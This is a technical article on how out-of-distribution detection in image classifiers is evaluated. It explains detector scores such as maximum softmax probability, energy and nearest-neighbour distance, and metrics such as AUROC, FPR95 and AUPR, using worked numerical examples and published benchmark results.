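# Evaluation protocols for out-of-distribution detection in image classifiers

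## What an out-of-distribution detection test is

An image classifier learns from labelled examples to assign each picture to one class from a fixed list, which has no entry for "none of these". *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a food classifier that labels a selfie as a dish. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection tries to flag such pictures so that nobody relies on the label. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) defines the task as predicting whether a test image belongs to none of the predefined classes. An image is in-distribution (ID) if it shows one of the classes and resembles the training images in kind, and it is an OOD image, or outlier, if it shows none of the classes.

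Classifiers often assign a high probability to a wrong label, which does more harm than a wrong label with a low probability. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) write in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* that classifiers "fail silently". They trained a network on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and fed it random noise. On average, the network assigned 91% probability to the digit it predicted.

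### From pixels to a score

The last steps of the computation explain a good part of this. A neural network passes the pixels through a series of layers. The layer before the last outputs some hundreds or thousands of numbers, the features, which summarise the picture in a form that helps to tell the classes apart. The last layer then adds up the features with a different set of weights for each class. Each sum is a logit, the raw evidence for one class. Finally the softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ of the $K$ classes into probabilities that add up to 1:

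$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

If a network with three classes outputs a logit of 5 for cat, 2 for dog and 0 for truck, the exponentials are about 148, 7.4 and 1, so cat gets a probability of 95%. Raising the cat logit to 7 increases that to 99%. According to Hendrycks and Gimpel, small changes in the logits produce near-certainty because the exponential grows so fast. Subtracting 10 from all three logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between logits. A picture with weak evidence for every class can therefore get the same 95% as a clear photograph of a cat.

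Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved a stronger result for networks built from ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. For almost every input $x$, as $x$ is multiplied by a growing factor $\alpha$, the softmax probability of one class tends to 1. This happens because the network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and inside each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. As $\alpha$ grows, $\alpha x$ eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on, the gaps between the logits grow in proportion to $\alpha$, provided that no two classes have identical weights in that region.

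The theorem does not directly cover real images, because their pixel values are bounded. So Hein and colleagues also scaled up random noise until a network trained on ordinary photographs assigned 99.9% probability to one class, then forced the pixel values back into the valid range. The network still assigned more than 95% probability to a single class for 99.9% of the resulting images.

None of this makes the probabilities useless. Hendrycks and Gimpel observed that the top probability tends to be lower for outliers than for images the classifier gets right, even where both are high. A detector can work with that difference. It needs a detector score, meaning a single number $S(x)$ for each image $x$, and a threshold $\lambda$ to compare it with. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, write the rule as

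$$G(x) = \begin{cases} \text{OOD} & \text{if } S(x) \ge \lambda \\ \text{ID} & \text{if } S(x) < \lambda \end{cases}$$

Here a high $S$ indicates an out-of-distribution image. Hendrycks and Gimpel used the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which is the probability the classifier assigns to its top class. A high MSP indicates an in-distribution image, so $S$ is the negative of MSP. Post-hoc detectors use the outputs or features of an already trained classifier without retraining it, and MSP is the simplest of them.

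### One complete test

Yang and colleagues' survey uses a standard pairing, CIFAR-10 against SVHN, as its example of an OOD benchmark. CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as airplane, bird and truck, and SVHN is a set of digits cropped from photographs of house numbers. Hein and colleagues ran this test, among others, and their figures for an ordinarily trained network illustrate how it works.

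They first trained the network on the CIFAR-10 training images. It misclassified 8.87% of the CIFAR-10 test images, which it had not seen, so it was a competent but not outstanding classifier. Next they recorded the top softmax probability for every test image, and the mean was 94.9%. They then did the same with SVHN images. The mean was still 80.0%, even though the network has no class for digits.

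The last step is to measure how well the top probability separates CIFAR-10 test images from SVHN images. The AUROC is the probability that a random CIFAR-10 image has a higher top probability than a random SVHN image. It was 85.0% here, where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation. The FPR95 is the share of SVHN images accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of the CIFAR-10 images, and it was 78.3%. Both measures use the same probabilities, but the detector seems decent by AUROC even though it rejects only about a fifth of the SVHN images at this threshold.

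The tester only needs to know which dataset each image came from, so nobody has to label outliers by hand and the test is easy to run on any pair of datasets. However, a detector also gets credit for picking up any difference between the two datasets, even one unrelated to what the pictures show.

### Six choices behind one number

A different tester could have arrived at other figures than 85.0% and 78.3% by changing any of six things.

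1. The score. Hein and colleagues used the top softmax probability. Other scores start from the logits, the features or the gradients, and Zhang and colleagues compare nearly 40 methods.
2. The metric. AUROC and FPR95 already give different impressions of one detector.
3. The outlier set. With classroom photographs in place of house numbers, the FPR95 of the same network falls from 78.3% to 66.7%.
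4. The tuning data. Many detectors have adjustable settings, and someone must choose them on some images. Zhang and colleagues set aside validation outliers for this, 1,000 images from 20 classes that do not occur among the test outliers. Several earlier papers, they note, tuned on the test images themselves.
5. The training data. Some methods add auxiliary outliers, OOD images that take part in training the classifier. When Hein and colleagues filled half of every training batch with synthetic noise, the AUROC against SVHN rose from 85.0% to 97.8%. Against CIFAR-100, a set of photographs much like CIFAR-10, it went from 85.6% to 85.0%.
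6. The classifier, including the classes it knows. A network trained on CIFAR-100 reached an AUROC of only 71.0% against SVHN. Reverse the original pair, so that the network learns house numbers and CIFAR-10 supplies the outliers, and the AUROC is 93.8%.

The last item involves no new detector. The detection score and the two datasets stay the same, but the AUROC changes by almost nine points depending on which dataset is treated as the known one, so an AUROC is hard to interpret without its full set-up.

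### The datasets that recur

Most published tests draw on a small stock of public datasets, nearly all of which other researchers built for other purposes.

- CIFAR-10: 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing.
- CIFAR-100: the same number of photographs at the same size and from the same parent collection, in 100 classes.
- SVHN: digits from street-level photographs of house numbers.
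- LSUN: a very large collection of scene photographs, such as bedrooms, classrooms and churches.
- Tiny ImageNet: shrunken photographs from 200 of the ImageNet classes.
- Textures: 5,640 images of surfaces and patterns.
- Places365: photographs of places in 365 categories of scene.
- iNaturalist: photographs of plants and animals in the wild, from which OOD tests use a selection of 10,000.
- ImageNet-1K: about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, with 50,000 more for validation, which OOD tests use as ID test images.

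CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K usually supply the known classes, and the other datasets supply the outliers. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 also serve as outliers for each other. Zhang and colleagues classify that pairing as near-OOD because the outliers resemble the known classes. For a CIFAR classifier, they classify digits, textures and scenes as far-OOD. These datasets are still in use. For example, *AOE* (2026), which proposes a new way to train with auxiliary outliers, reports its CIFAR-100 results against CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet, MNIST, SVHN, Textures and Places365.

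### Four tasks that share methods

OOD detection is closely related to three other tasks, and a method built for one often works on another with little change. Their names often cause confusion.

Like OOD detection in image classification, open-set recognition aims to label the known classes correctly and flag everything else. Its benchmarks, however, split a single dataset by class, for instance by training on six CIFAR-10 classes and adding the other four at test time. In *OpenOOD*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) regard this protocol as the only difference between the two tasks. In the earlier survey, Yang, Zhou and colleagues also say that open-set recognition discourages extra training data, because its theory bounds the risk from unknown inputs and outside data would interfere with that bound.

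When a single dataset's classes are split into known and unknown, all the images come from the same source, so a detector cannot rely on differences in camera or file processing. Zhang and colleagues object that the split leaves only a handful of classes, which makes the task less like the ones deployed classifiers face. An OOD benchmark keeps the whole training set but takes its outliers from other sources, so a detector may be able to use those differences.

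Anomaly detection treats all normal images as one group and does not classify them further. The survey's example is a "not-hotdog" detector, which counts steak, rice and cats as anomalies and ignores the difference between French and American hot dogs. An anomaly may also be a flaw in the right kind of object, such as a scratch on a factory part. Definitions of the term vary. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use it only when the training data has not been cleaned and may include some anomalies. They call the version with clean data and a single known class novelty detection, and treat it as the extreme case of open-set recognition. The standard factory benchmark in *OpenOOD* is called anomaly detection even though its training images are all free of defects. Salehi and colleagues concede that people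 use the names interchangeably.

The last related problem is detecting a classifier's own errors, which can occur even when the image shows a familiar class. If a classifier labels a photograph of a cat "dog", an OOD detector should accept the image because cats are among the classifier's known classes, but an error detector should flag it. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested MSP on both problems in the same paper, but later research mostly treated them separately. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) argues for bringing them together again. It compares scores from OOD detection, error detection and selective classification (in which a classifier may decline to answer) on a common range of failures. This is useful in practice because someone who acts on a label wants to know whether it is wrong, and an unknown object is only one possible reason.

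The 2016 work also began with that wider worry. Hendrycks and Gimpel wrote that estimating when a model is in error is of great concern to AI safety, citing *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), which lists five research problems about accidents in machine learning. One of these concerns systems that perform badly on inputs unlike their training data but still output high confidence. Both papers give the example of a medical classifier whose wrong diagnosis comes with such high confidence that no human checks it. Amodei and colleagues set two goals for a model in unfamiliar conditions, that it often performs well and that it "knows when it is performing badly". New classes can create such conditions, but so can other changes. In their speech example, a recogniser trained on clean recordings does very poorly on noisy ones, often with high confidence, and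 the noisy recordings need not contain any new words.

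## The maximum softmax probability baseline and later scores

Hendrycks and Gimpel offered MSP as a baseline, a deliberately simple method for later detectors to beat. For a classifier with logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ the detector score is

$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = -\max_k p_k = -\max_k \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Computing the maximum softmax probability takes one pass of the image through the classifier. The method has no settings to choose and needs neither outliers nor any record of the training images.

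### The 2016 experiments

Hendrycks and Gimpel trained three image classifiers. The MNIST classifier was a small network with three layers of 256 units, and it misclassified 1.69% of the test digits. The CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 classifiers were wide residual networks, a much deeper design suited to photographs, with test errors of 4.96% and 20.7%.

The CIFAR classifiers were tested on photographs from SUN (a collection covering 397 kinds of scene) and images of random noise. The MNIST classifier was tested on handwritten characters (Omniglot), letters in printed typefaces (notMNIST), black-and-white CIFAR-10 photographs, and two kinds of noise.

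| Known classes | Outliers | AUROC | Mean top probability on the outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SUN scenes | 95% | 72% |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 97% | 77% |
| CIFAR-100 | SUN scenes | 91% | 56% |
| CIFAR-100 | Gaussian noise | 88% | 77% |
| MNIST | Omniglot | 96% | 86% |
| MNIST | notMNIST | 85% | 92% |
| MNIST | CIFAR-10, black and white | 95% | 87% |
| MNIST | Gaussian noise | 90% | 91% |
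| MNIST | Uniform noise | 99% | 83% |

SVHN is not among these outliers, so the CIFAR-10 against SVHN test that later papers routinely report has no counterpart in the 2016 results.

The paper's general method counts only ID test images that the classifier labels correctly, but its section on images mentions the whole test set. The reported proportions suggest that only correctly labeled images were counted. ID images make up 33% of the mix when CIFAR-10 is combined with SUN but only 27% when CIFAR-100 is, although both test sets hold 10,000 images. The difference matters most for CIFAR-100, where the classifier mislabels a fifth of the test images. The mean top probability on those errors was 66%, so leaving them out removes many of the ID images that MSP would have flagged as OOD.

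Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried MSP on text and speech. Their worst result was an AUROC of 61%, for a part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper text and tested on weblogs. They note that the weblogs were unusually close to the training text.

### How a misleading probability can still rank images

On MNIST, MSP separates Gaussian noise from digits with an AUROC of 90%, even though the classifier assigns the noise a mean top probability of 91%. The mean for misclassified digits is lower, at 86%.

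AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can be high even when the classifier assigns high probabilities to noise images. Suppose a digit classifier gives five digits top probabilities of 99.9%, 99.8%, 99.5%, 99% and 90%, and gives five noise images 98%, 97%, 95%, 85% and 80%, an average of 91%. There are 25 ways to pair a digit with a noise image, and the digit has the higher probability in 22 of them, so the AUROC is 88%.

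The threshold therefore has to come from the scores of ID images. Someone who read the probabilities literally and accepted every image above 90% would accept three of the five noise images. A threshold of 98.5% rejects all five and keeps four of the five digits.

The mean maximum softmax probability on outliers is a poor measure for comparing detection across classifiers. The CIFAR-10 classifier gives SUN scenes a mean of 72% and the CIFAR-100 classifier only 56%, but the AUROC is lower for CIFAR-100, probably because a classifier with 100 classes is also less certain about in-distribution images.

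### What the softmax removes

Take three images and a classifier with three classes. The third image has the same logits as the second, plus 5.

| Image | Logits | MSP | Maximum logit | Log of summed exponentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 2, 1 | 0.94 | 5 | 5.07 |
| B | 2, 1.5, 1 | 0.51 | 2 | 2.68 |
| C | 7, 6.5, 6 | 0.51 | 7 | 7.68 |

MSP ignores the overall level of the logits. It rates B and C as equally abnormal and A as the most normal of the three. The scores in the other two columns rate C as more normal than A. Image C has strong evidence for all three classes but does not clearly favor one, as one would expect of a dog that could belong to any of three similar breeds.

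Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, argued that such images are common once a classifier has many classes. ImageNet-1K contains many classes that look alike, and the softmax spreads probability over them. MSP then flags a familiar animal because its exact class is hard to determine. They proposed the maximum logit instead:

$$S_{\text{max}}(x) = -\max_k z_k$$

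This score uses the logits before the softmax and requires no fitting or tuning. On CIFAR-10 its average AUROC was close to that of MSP, at 90.22% against 90.08%. The gain over MSP was larger with a network trained on ImageNet-1K, where the average rose from 85.2% to 87.2%, and with one trained on the scene classes of Places365, where it rose from 76.0% to 85.8%.

Much of the last figure comes from one artificial outlier set, computer-generated blobs, on which the AUROC rose from 72% to 98%. Without the blobs, the average gain shrinks from about ten points to six. The gain was three points on photographs from 69 scene classes outside Places365, the hardest set for that classifier. On one kind of noise, the AUROC of the ImageNet classifier fell from 89% to 79%.

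### The energy score

The final column of the example is the energy score with its sign reversed. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, defined it as

$$S_{\text{energy}}(x) = E(x) = -T \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k / T}$$

The temperature $T$ rescales the logits. Liu and colleagues tried values from 1 to 1,000 and found that larger ones made ID images and outliers harder to tell apart, so they set $T = 1$ and call the score parameter-free.

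At that setting the sum of exponentials lies between its largest term and $K$ times that term, so

$$\max_k z_k \;\le\; -E(x) \;\le\; \max_k z_k + \log K$$

With ten classes the two scores can differ by at most 2.3, which is why they often give similar results. Energy is also tied to MSP by an identity:

$$\log \text{MSP}(x) = \max_k z_k + E(x)$$

For image C this gives $7 - 7.68 = -0.68$, and $e^{-0.68}$ is 0.51. ID images tend to have a higher maximum logit and a lower energy, which partly cancel in the sum. Liu and colleagues attribute MSP's weakness to this. In their example, a CIFAR-10 image and an SVHN image have top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but negative energies of 11.19 and 7.11.

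"Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection" also claims that energy is aligned with the probability density of the images, because training lowers the energy of training examples. This argument is incomplete, because the usual training loss depends only on the softmax probabilities and so does not fix the overall level of the logits. Energy depends on that level, unlike MSP. The level may still carry information, since the network computes it with the same features and weights as the differences between logits, but this has to be tested empirically.

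The energy score did better than maximum softmax probability on average, but not in every case. For a CIFAR-10 classifier tested on six outlier sets, switching to energy reduced the average FPR95 from 51.0% to 33.0%. The average AUROC rose by only one point, from 90.9% to 91.9%, and on Textures it fell from 88.5% to 85.2%. For a CIFAR-100 classifier, the average FPR95 fell from 80.4% to 73.6%.

### Distance to the training images

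Some detectors skip the class scores and ask how far an image lies from the training images in the space of features. An earlier distance-based detector, Mahalanobis, models the features of each class as a bell-shaped cloud. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, ran a statistical test on real features and found that they do not have that shape. Their own score assumes no shape at all. It is the distance to the $m$-th nearest training image:

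$$S_{\text{NN}}(x) = \lVert \bar{h}(x) - \bar{h}_{(m)} \rVert_2, \qquad \bar{h}(x) = \frac{h(x)}{\lVert h(x) \rVert_2}$$

Here $h(x)$ is the image's feature vector, and dividing it by its length leaves only its direction. The vector $\bar{h}_{(m)}$ is the $m$-th closest training feature vector after all of them are scaled the same way.

Unlike MSP, the detector must store a feature vector for every training image, which for CIFAR-10 means 50,000 vectors of 512 numbers each. The user must also choose $m$. Sun and colleagues tried ten values from 1 to 5,000 on validation data and chose 50 for CIFAR-10 and 200 for CIFAR-100.

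With the same CIFAR-10 classifier, the average FPR95 over five outlier sets was 57.7% for MSP, 38.0% for energy and 29.2% for the nearest-neighbour distance. The nearest-neighbour distance did far better than energy on Textures (26.7% against 55.2%) but worse on Places365 (47.8% against 42.8%).

Sun and colleagues then retrained the classifier with a contrastive loss, which pulls images of the same class together in feature space. The average FPR95 of the distance score fell to 11.1%. The 57.7% for MSP came from a different classifier, so the two results differ in both classifier and score.

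### Reshaping the activations

A third approach keeps an output score such as energy but alters the features, also called activations, before the last layer turns them into logits. *ReAct* (2021) caps them at a value $c$:

$$\bar{h}_i = \min(h_i, c), \qquad \bar{z} = W^{\top} \bar{h} + b$$

where $W$ and $b$ are the weights and constants of the trained last layer. Suppose an outlier has activations of 0.5, 0.2 and 9, and an ID image has 1.8, 1.9 and 1.7. If the winning class simply adds them up, the logits are 9.7 and 5.4, so the outlier looks more normal. With a cap of 2 they become 2.7 and 5.4. The aim is to limit the damage from a few abnormally large values while leaving most ID activations alone. The cap comes from ID images: at the 90th percentile, for example, 90% of their activations lie below it. Somebody still has to choose the percentile.

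ASH, introduced in *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), removes a large portion of an image's activations, lightly adjusts the rest and then computes the energy score. The cutoff is based on each image's own activations, so the method needs no training statistics, but the share of activations to remove must be set. The paper reported better results than all contemporary methods in tests using three ID datasets and ten outlier sets.

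Djurisic, Liu and Nikolic (2024), two of whom had worked on ASH, wrote in *Logit Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that many detectors often lose performance when moved to a different network architecture. They proposed rescaling the logits to address this.

| Score | What it reads | What somebody must fit or choose |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | Probabilities | Nothing |
| Maximum logit | Logits | Nothing |
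| Energy | Logits | Temperature, normally left at 1 |
| Nearest neighbour | Features | Stored training features, and $m$ |
| ReAct | Features and last layer | The cap, from ID activations at a chosen percentile |
| ASH | Activations and the layers after them | The share of activations to remove |

Who can use a detector depends on which values it needs from the network. Gomes, Alberge and colleagues (2022) point out in *IGEOOD* that customers of an online classification service often see only its outputs. If the service returns probabilities, a customer can compute MSP but not the maximum logit or energy, because the softmax removes the overall level of the logits. The nearest-neighbour distance, ReAct and ASH all need access to the inside of the network.

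### MSP in comparisons from 2025 and 2026

*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared 22 scores on classifiers for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and two other label sets. It looked for groups of leading scores whose results did not differ significantly. MSP and other probability-based scores were best at detecting a classifier's own errors on known classes. This fits what MSP measures, since a small gap between the top classes suggests that a mistake is likely.

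Different scores did best on outliers. On convolutional networks, energy and the maximum logit did best when the outliers resembled the known classes, and feature-based scores did best when the outliers were more distant. On vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, the best scores were mostly those that measure the error in reconstructing an image's features from the typical directions of the training features. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also cite a benchmark of medical images in which no score beat MSP across all sources of failure.

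The 2026 comparison by Rozumnyi and colleagues is kinder to MSP than the older papers would suggest. They ran 21 post-hoc detectors on eight ImageNet-1K classifiers, using as outliers 655 images from the ImageNet-1K validation set itself that turned out to show none of the 1,000 classes. These are the results for three of the classifiers, with FPR95 first and AUROC second, in per cent:

| Score | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | EVA02-L |
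|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 85.8 / 71.8 | 78.3 / 75.5 | 70.5 / 74.4 |
| Maximum logit | 87.0 / 71.8 | 74.4 / 78.6 | 67.8 / 72.0 |
| Energy | 88.9 / 71.5 | 74.5 / 78.3 | 67.2 / 68.9 |
| Nearest neighbour | 91.5 / 54.1 | 83.5 / 69.5 | 75.3 / 78.3 |
| ReAct with energy | 96.9 / 54.5 | 78.5 / 76.2 | 66.7 / 70.4 |
| ASH | 86.4 / 70.4 | 95.7 / 56.0 | 87.2 / 65.4 |

ResNet-50 is an older convolutional network, and the other two are vision transformers with more pre-training. On ResNet-50, none of the five later scores beats MSP on either metric. Across all eight classifiers, energy does better than MSP on FPR95 for seven but worse on AUROC for five. ASH does worse than MSP on all eight by both metrics, and on one of them its AUROC is 47.6%, which is below chance. Djurisic and colleagues described this problem with new architectures.

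Small gaps in this table mean little, because with 655 outliers the margin of error on an FPR95 can reach 3.9 points either way. The test is also unusually hard, because more than half of the outliers show a close relative of a known class, such as another breed or species. An unlisted breed may well produce large logits for several listed ones, like image C in the example, and then the maximum logit and energy would accept it. The comparison did not test this explanation. Even on this test, the best detector for each of the three classifiers is from the Mahalanobis family, with an FPR95 between 5 and 10 points lower than MSP's.

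### The use of a baseline with nothing to tune

Maximum softmax probability (MSP) rarely outperforms other detectors, but it is still useful in a protocol because it has nothing to tune. Gomes and colleagues warn that papers tune their detectors in different ways and that comparisons should take this into account. With MSP, nobody can worsen the result by choosing poor settings or improve it by tuning on the test outliers. If its result differs between two papers that use the same datasets, the cause must be the classifier or the handling of the images.

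The FPR95 reported for MSP can vary widely between papers, even on the same pair of datasets. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, Hein and colleagues measured 78.3%, Sun and colleagues 59.7%, and Liu and colleagues 48.5%. Sun and colleagues also measured 28.0% for the nearest-neighbour distance, an improvement of about 32 percentage points over MSP on the same classifier. Comparing that result with the MSP figure from Hein and colleagues would overstate the improvement as about 50 points.

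Hendrycks and Gimpel's 2016 advice avoids this error. They told later researchers to compute MSP afresh on whatever classifier the new detector uses, without trying to match the 2016 paper's exact figures, datasets or networks.

Hendrycks and colleagues later suggested the maximum logit as the new baseline for classifiers with many classes, and energy at $T = 1$ also has no settings to tune. Reporting either score next to MSP shows how much of a method's improvement over MSP comes from using logits instead of softmax probabilities. In the CIFAR-10 comparison by Sun and colleagues, the nearest-neighbour distance lowers average FPR95 by 28.5 points relative to MSP, while energy lowers it by about 20 points without storing any training data.

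## Measuring a detector with AUROC, FPR95 and AUPR

OOD papers usually report AUROC and FPR95, and often the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), instead of accuracy. Accuracy is the share of images a detector puts on the right side of the threshold. Hendrycks and Gimpel advised against it because one kind of image may far outnumber the other. If one input in 1,000 is an outlier, a detector that never flags anything is right 99.9% of the time.

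A small example is enough to compute all three by hand. Take 20 ID images, five outliers and two detectors, A and B. Both detectors give the ID images the scores 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 20, where a higher score indicates a more abnormal image. They differ only on the outliers:

- Detector A: 18.2, 18.4, 18.5, 18.6, 18.8
- Detector B: 10.5, 22, 24, 27, 30

### AUROC

Pairing each of the 20 ID images with each of the five outliers gives 100 pairs. Under detector A, each outlier scores higher than 18 ID images, which makes 90 correctly ordered pairs. Under detector B, four outliers score higher than all 20 ID images and the fifth scores higher than ten, which also makes 90. Both detectors therefore have an AUROC of 90%.

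A tie counts as half a pair, as the survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) specifies. Ties can matter for MSP because 32-bit arithmetic rounds probabilities extremely close to 1 to exactly 1, which can give different images the same score.

AUROC stands for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve is drawn by starting with a threshold above every score and lowering it. The curve rises by 1/5, the share of outliers caught, each time the threshold passes an outlier's score, and moves right by 1/20, the share of ID images flagged, each time it passes an ID image's score. The area under the curve consists of rectangles of area 1/100, one for each correctly ordered pair, so it equals 90/100.

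The same formula works for other detection problems. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* applies it to a classifier's own errors by changing the labels, although researchers in failure detection also use risk-coverage curves. Factory-defect tests use the formula along with metrics for locating the defect.

Hendrycks and Gimpel offered a scale, which they called debatable and imprecise, on which 90% and above is excellent.

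### FPR95

Accepting 95% of the ID images means accepting 19 of the 20, so the threshold lies between 19 and 20. Detector A then accepts all five outliers, so its FPR95 is 100% despite its excellent AUROC. Detector B accepts only the outlier at 10.5, so its FPR95 is 20%.

AUROC combines the results at every threshold, while FPR95 uses only the threshold that separates the most abnormal 5% of ID images from the rest. Detector A scores its outliers just below that threshold.

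Less extreme cases occur in practice. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 post-hoc detectors on medical images. On near-OOD images, RankFeat and OpenMax had almost the same average AUROC, 57.3% and 57.1%, but their average FPR95 was 80.4% and 90.0% respectively.

If the ID scores and the outlier scores both follow bell curves of the same width, with means $d$ standard deviations apart, AUROC does determine FPR95:

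$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad \text{FPR95} = \Phi(1.645 - d)$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable lies below $t$. An AUROC of 85% then corresponds to an FPR95 of 57%. At 90% it is 43%, at 95% it is 25%, and only at 99% does it fall to 5%. So a detector can order nine pairs out of ten correctly and still accept over 40% of the outliers, even with scores this well behaved.

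The CIFAR-10 network that Hein and colleagues tested against SVHN had an AUROC of 85.0% and an FPR95 of 78.3%, which is worse than the bell curves predict for that AUROC. One likely reason is that the network misclassifies almost 9% of CIFAR-10 images. These images probably fill much of the 5% tail and push the threshold into the range where the outliers lie.

Bad labels in the ID test set can have the same effect. The 5% tail of the ImageNet-1K validation set holds 2,500 of its 50,000 images. Before setting any threshold, Rozumnyi and colleagues removed 1,635 images from the set, made up of 655 they considered outliers and 980 for which the annotators could not settle on a label.

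### Which images count as positive

The false positive rate at 95% true positive rate has two meanings, depending on which images count as positive. If ID images are positive, it is the share of outliers accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of ID images. If outliers are positive, it is the share of ID images flagged when the threshold flags 95% of outliers.

Catching at least 95% of five outliers means catching all five. Detector A catches them all with a threshold just below 18.2, which also flags two ID images. Detector B needs a threshold just below 10.5, which flags ten ID images.

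| Meaning of FPR95 | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Outliers accepted, with 95% of ID images accepted | 100% | 20% |
| ID images flagged, with 95% of outliers caught | 10% | 50% |

Detector B is far better by the first definition and far worse by the second. Each detector's AUROC is the same under both, because reversing the scores and the labels together doesn't change which pairs are ordered correctly.

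The two definitions also agree when the two groups' scores form bell curves of equal width. They differ when one group's scores are more spread out, as one might expect of outliers from many sources. For example, if the outlier scores have twice the standard deviation of the ID scores and the means are three ID standard deviations apart, the AUROC is 91%, but FPR95 is 25% by the first definition and 61% by the second.

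Both definitions of FPR95 have been in use for years. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), which introduced the detector ODIN, treats ID images as positive and measures the share of outliers accepted. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, treat outliers as positive and measure false alarms on ID images. They report that MSP with CIFAR-10 classifiers wrongly flags an average of 34.9% of CIFAR-10 images. The 78.3% from Hein and colleagues measures a different error, the share of SVHN images accepted as ID.

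In a current benchmark, Rozumnyi and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of ID images. In the OpenOOD v1.5 paper, Zhang and colleagues treat outliers as the positive class, citing the usual convention in machine learning, and list the "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate" among their metrics. Taken literally, this is the share of ID images flagged as outliers when the detector correctly flags 95% of outliers.

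Gutbrod and colleagues use OpenOOD's metrics, extend its code and also treat outliers as positive, but they define FPR95 as the false positive rate when 95% of the ID data is correctly classified. With outliers as positive, that rate would be 5% for every detector, whereas their averages range from 12% to 93%. They must have meant one of the two usual definitions, but it is unclear from their wording which one.

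Papers on detecting outliers in graph data also define false positives inconsistently. *What Information Matters?* (2026) counts ID samples flagged as outliers, the 2025 graph survey counts outliers accepted as ID, and *GOLD* (2025) gives both definitions in the same paragraph. Software differs too, with the Python library pytorch-ood labeling outliers as positive (*Source code for pytorch_ood.utils.metrics*) and another library, detectors, labeling ID images as positive.

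Anyone unsure about evaluation code can test it on detectors A and B, for which it should return either 100% and 20% or 10% and 50%. *Unified Out Of Distribution Detection* (2023) has an unambiguous notation for published results, FPR(S-OOD)@TPR(ID)=95, where S-OOD stands for outliers with a semantic shift.

The first definition has the practical advantage that an operator can find the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images using only a held-out set of them. Finding the threshold that catches 95% of outliers requires a representative sample of future outliers. The second definition is still useful when a missed outlier is dangerous, because it measures how many false alarms result from catching nearly all outliers. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich defend their metric on those grounds.

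### AUPR and the mix of images

Precision is the share of flagged images that really are outliers, and recall is the share of outliers that the detector flags. AUPR is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall as the threshold moves. The graph survey computes it as average precision:

$$\text{AUPR} = \sum_{j} (R_j - R_{j-1})\, P_j$$

Here $P_j$ and $R_j$ are the precision and recall after flagging every image down to the $j$-th highest score. Recall rises only when the threshold passes an outlier, so in the example AUPR is the mean of the precisions at the five outliers. Under detector A, two ID images score higher than any outlier. The precisions are 1/3, 2/4, 3/5, 4/6 and 5/7, and their mean is 56%. Under detector B, the first four precisions are 1 and the last is 5/15, so the mean is 87%.

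If we add ID images until there are ten at each score from 1 to 20, both detectors keep the same AUROC and FPR95. But 20 ID images now score higher than detector A's top outlier, so its AUPR falls from 56% to 13%. Detector B's AUPR falls only from 87% to 81%, because its top four outliers still have no ID images above them.

Hendrycks and Gimpel's results show the same dependence on real data. Four of their tests, two on text and two on images, had an AUROC of 95%:

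| Known classes | Outliers | Outliers in the mix | AUPR, outliers positive | AUPR, ID positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 Reuters news subjects | 12 other subjects | 7.2% | 60% | 100% |
| IMDB film reviews | Product reviews | 11% | 60% | 99% |
| MNIST | CIFAR-10, black and white | 50% | 95% | 95% |
| CIFAR-10 | SUN scenes | 67% | 97% | 89% |

The classifiers also differ, so the mix may not explain the whole difference, but both AUPR columns follow it closely. A detector that scores at random has an AUPR about equal to the share of positive examples, so Hendrycks and Gimpel print that baseline next to every result. An AUPR of 60% is a large improvement over a baseline of 7.2%, but it would be worse than chance on the CIFAR-10 and SUN mix.

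Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich instead used one outlier for every five ID images in all their experiments, so a random detector's AUPR is always about 17%. Their AUPR figures are therefore comparable with each other, but not with those from papers that use another ratio.

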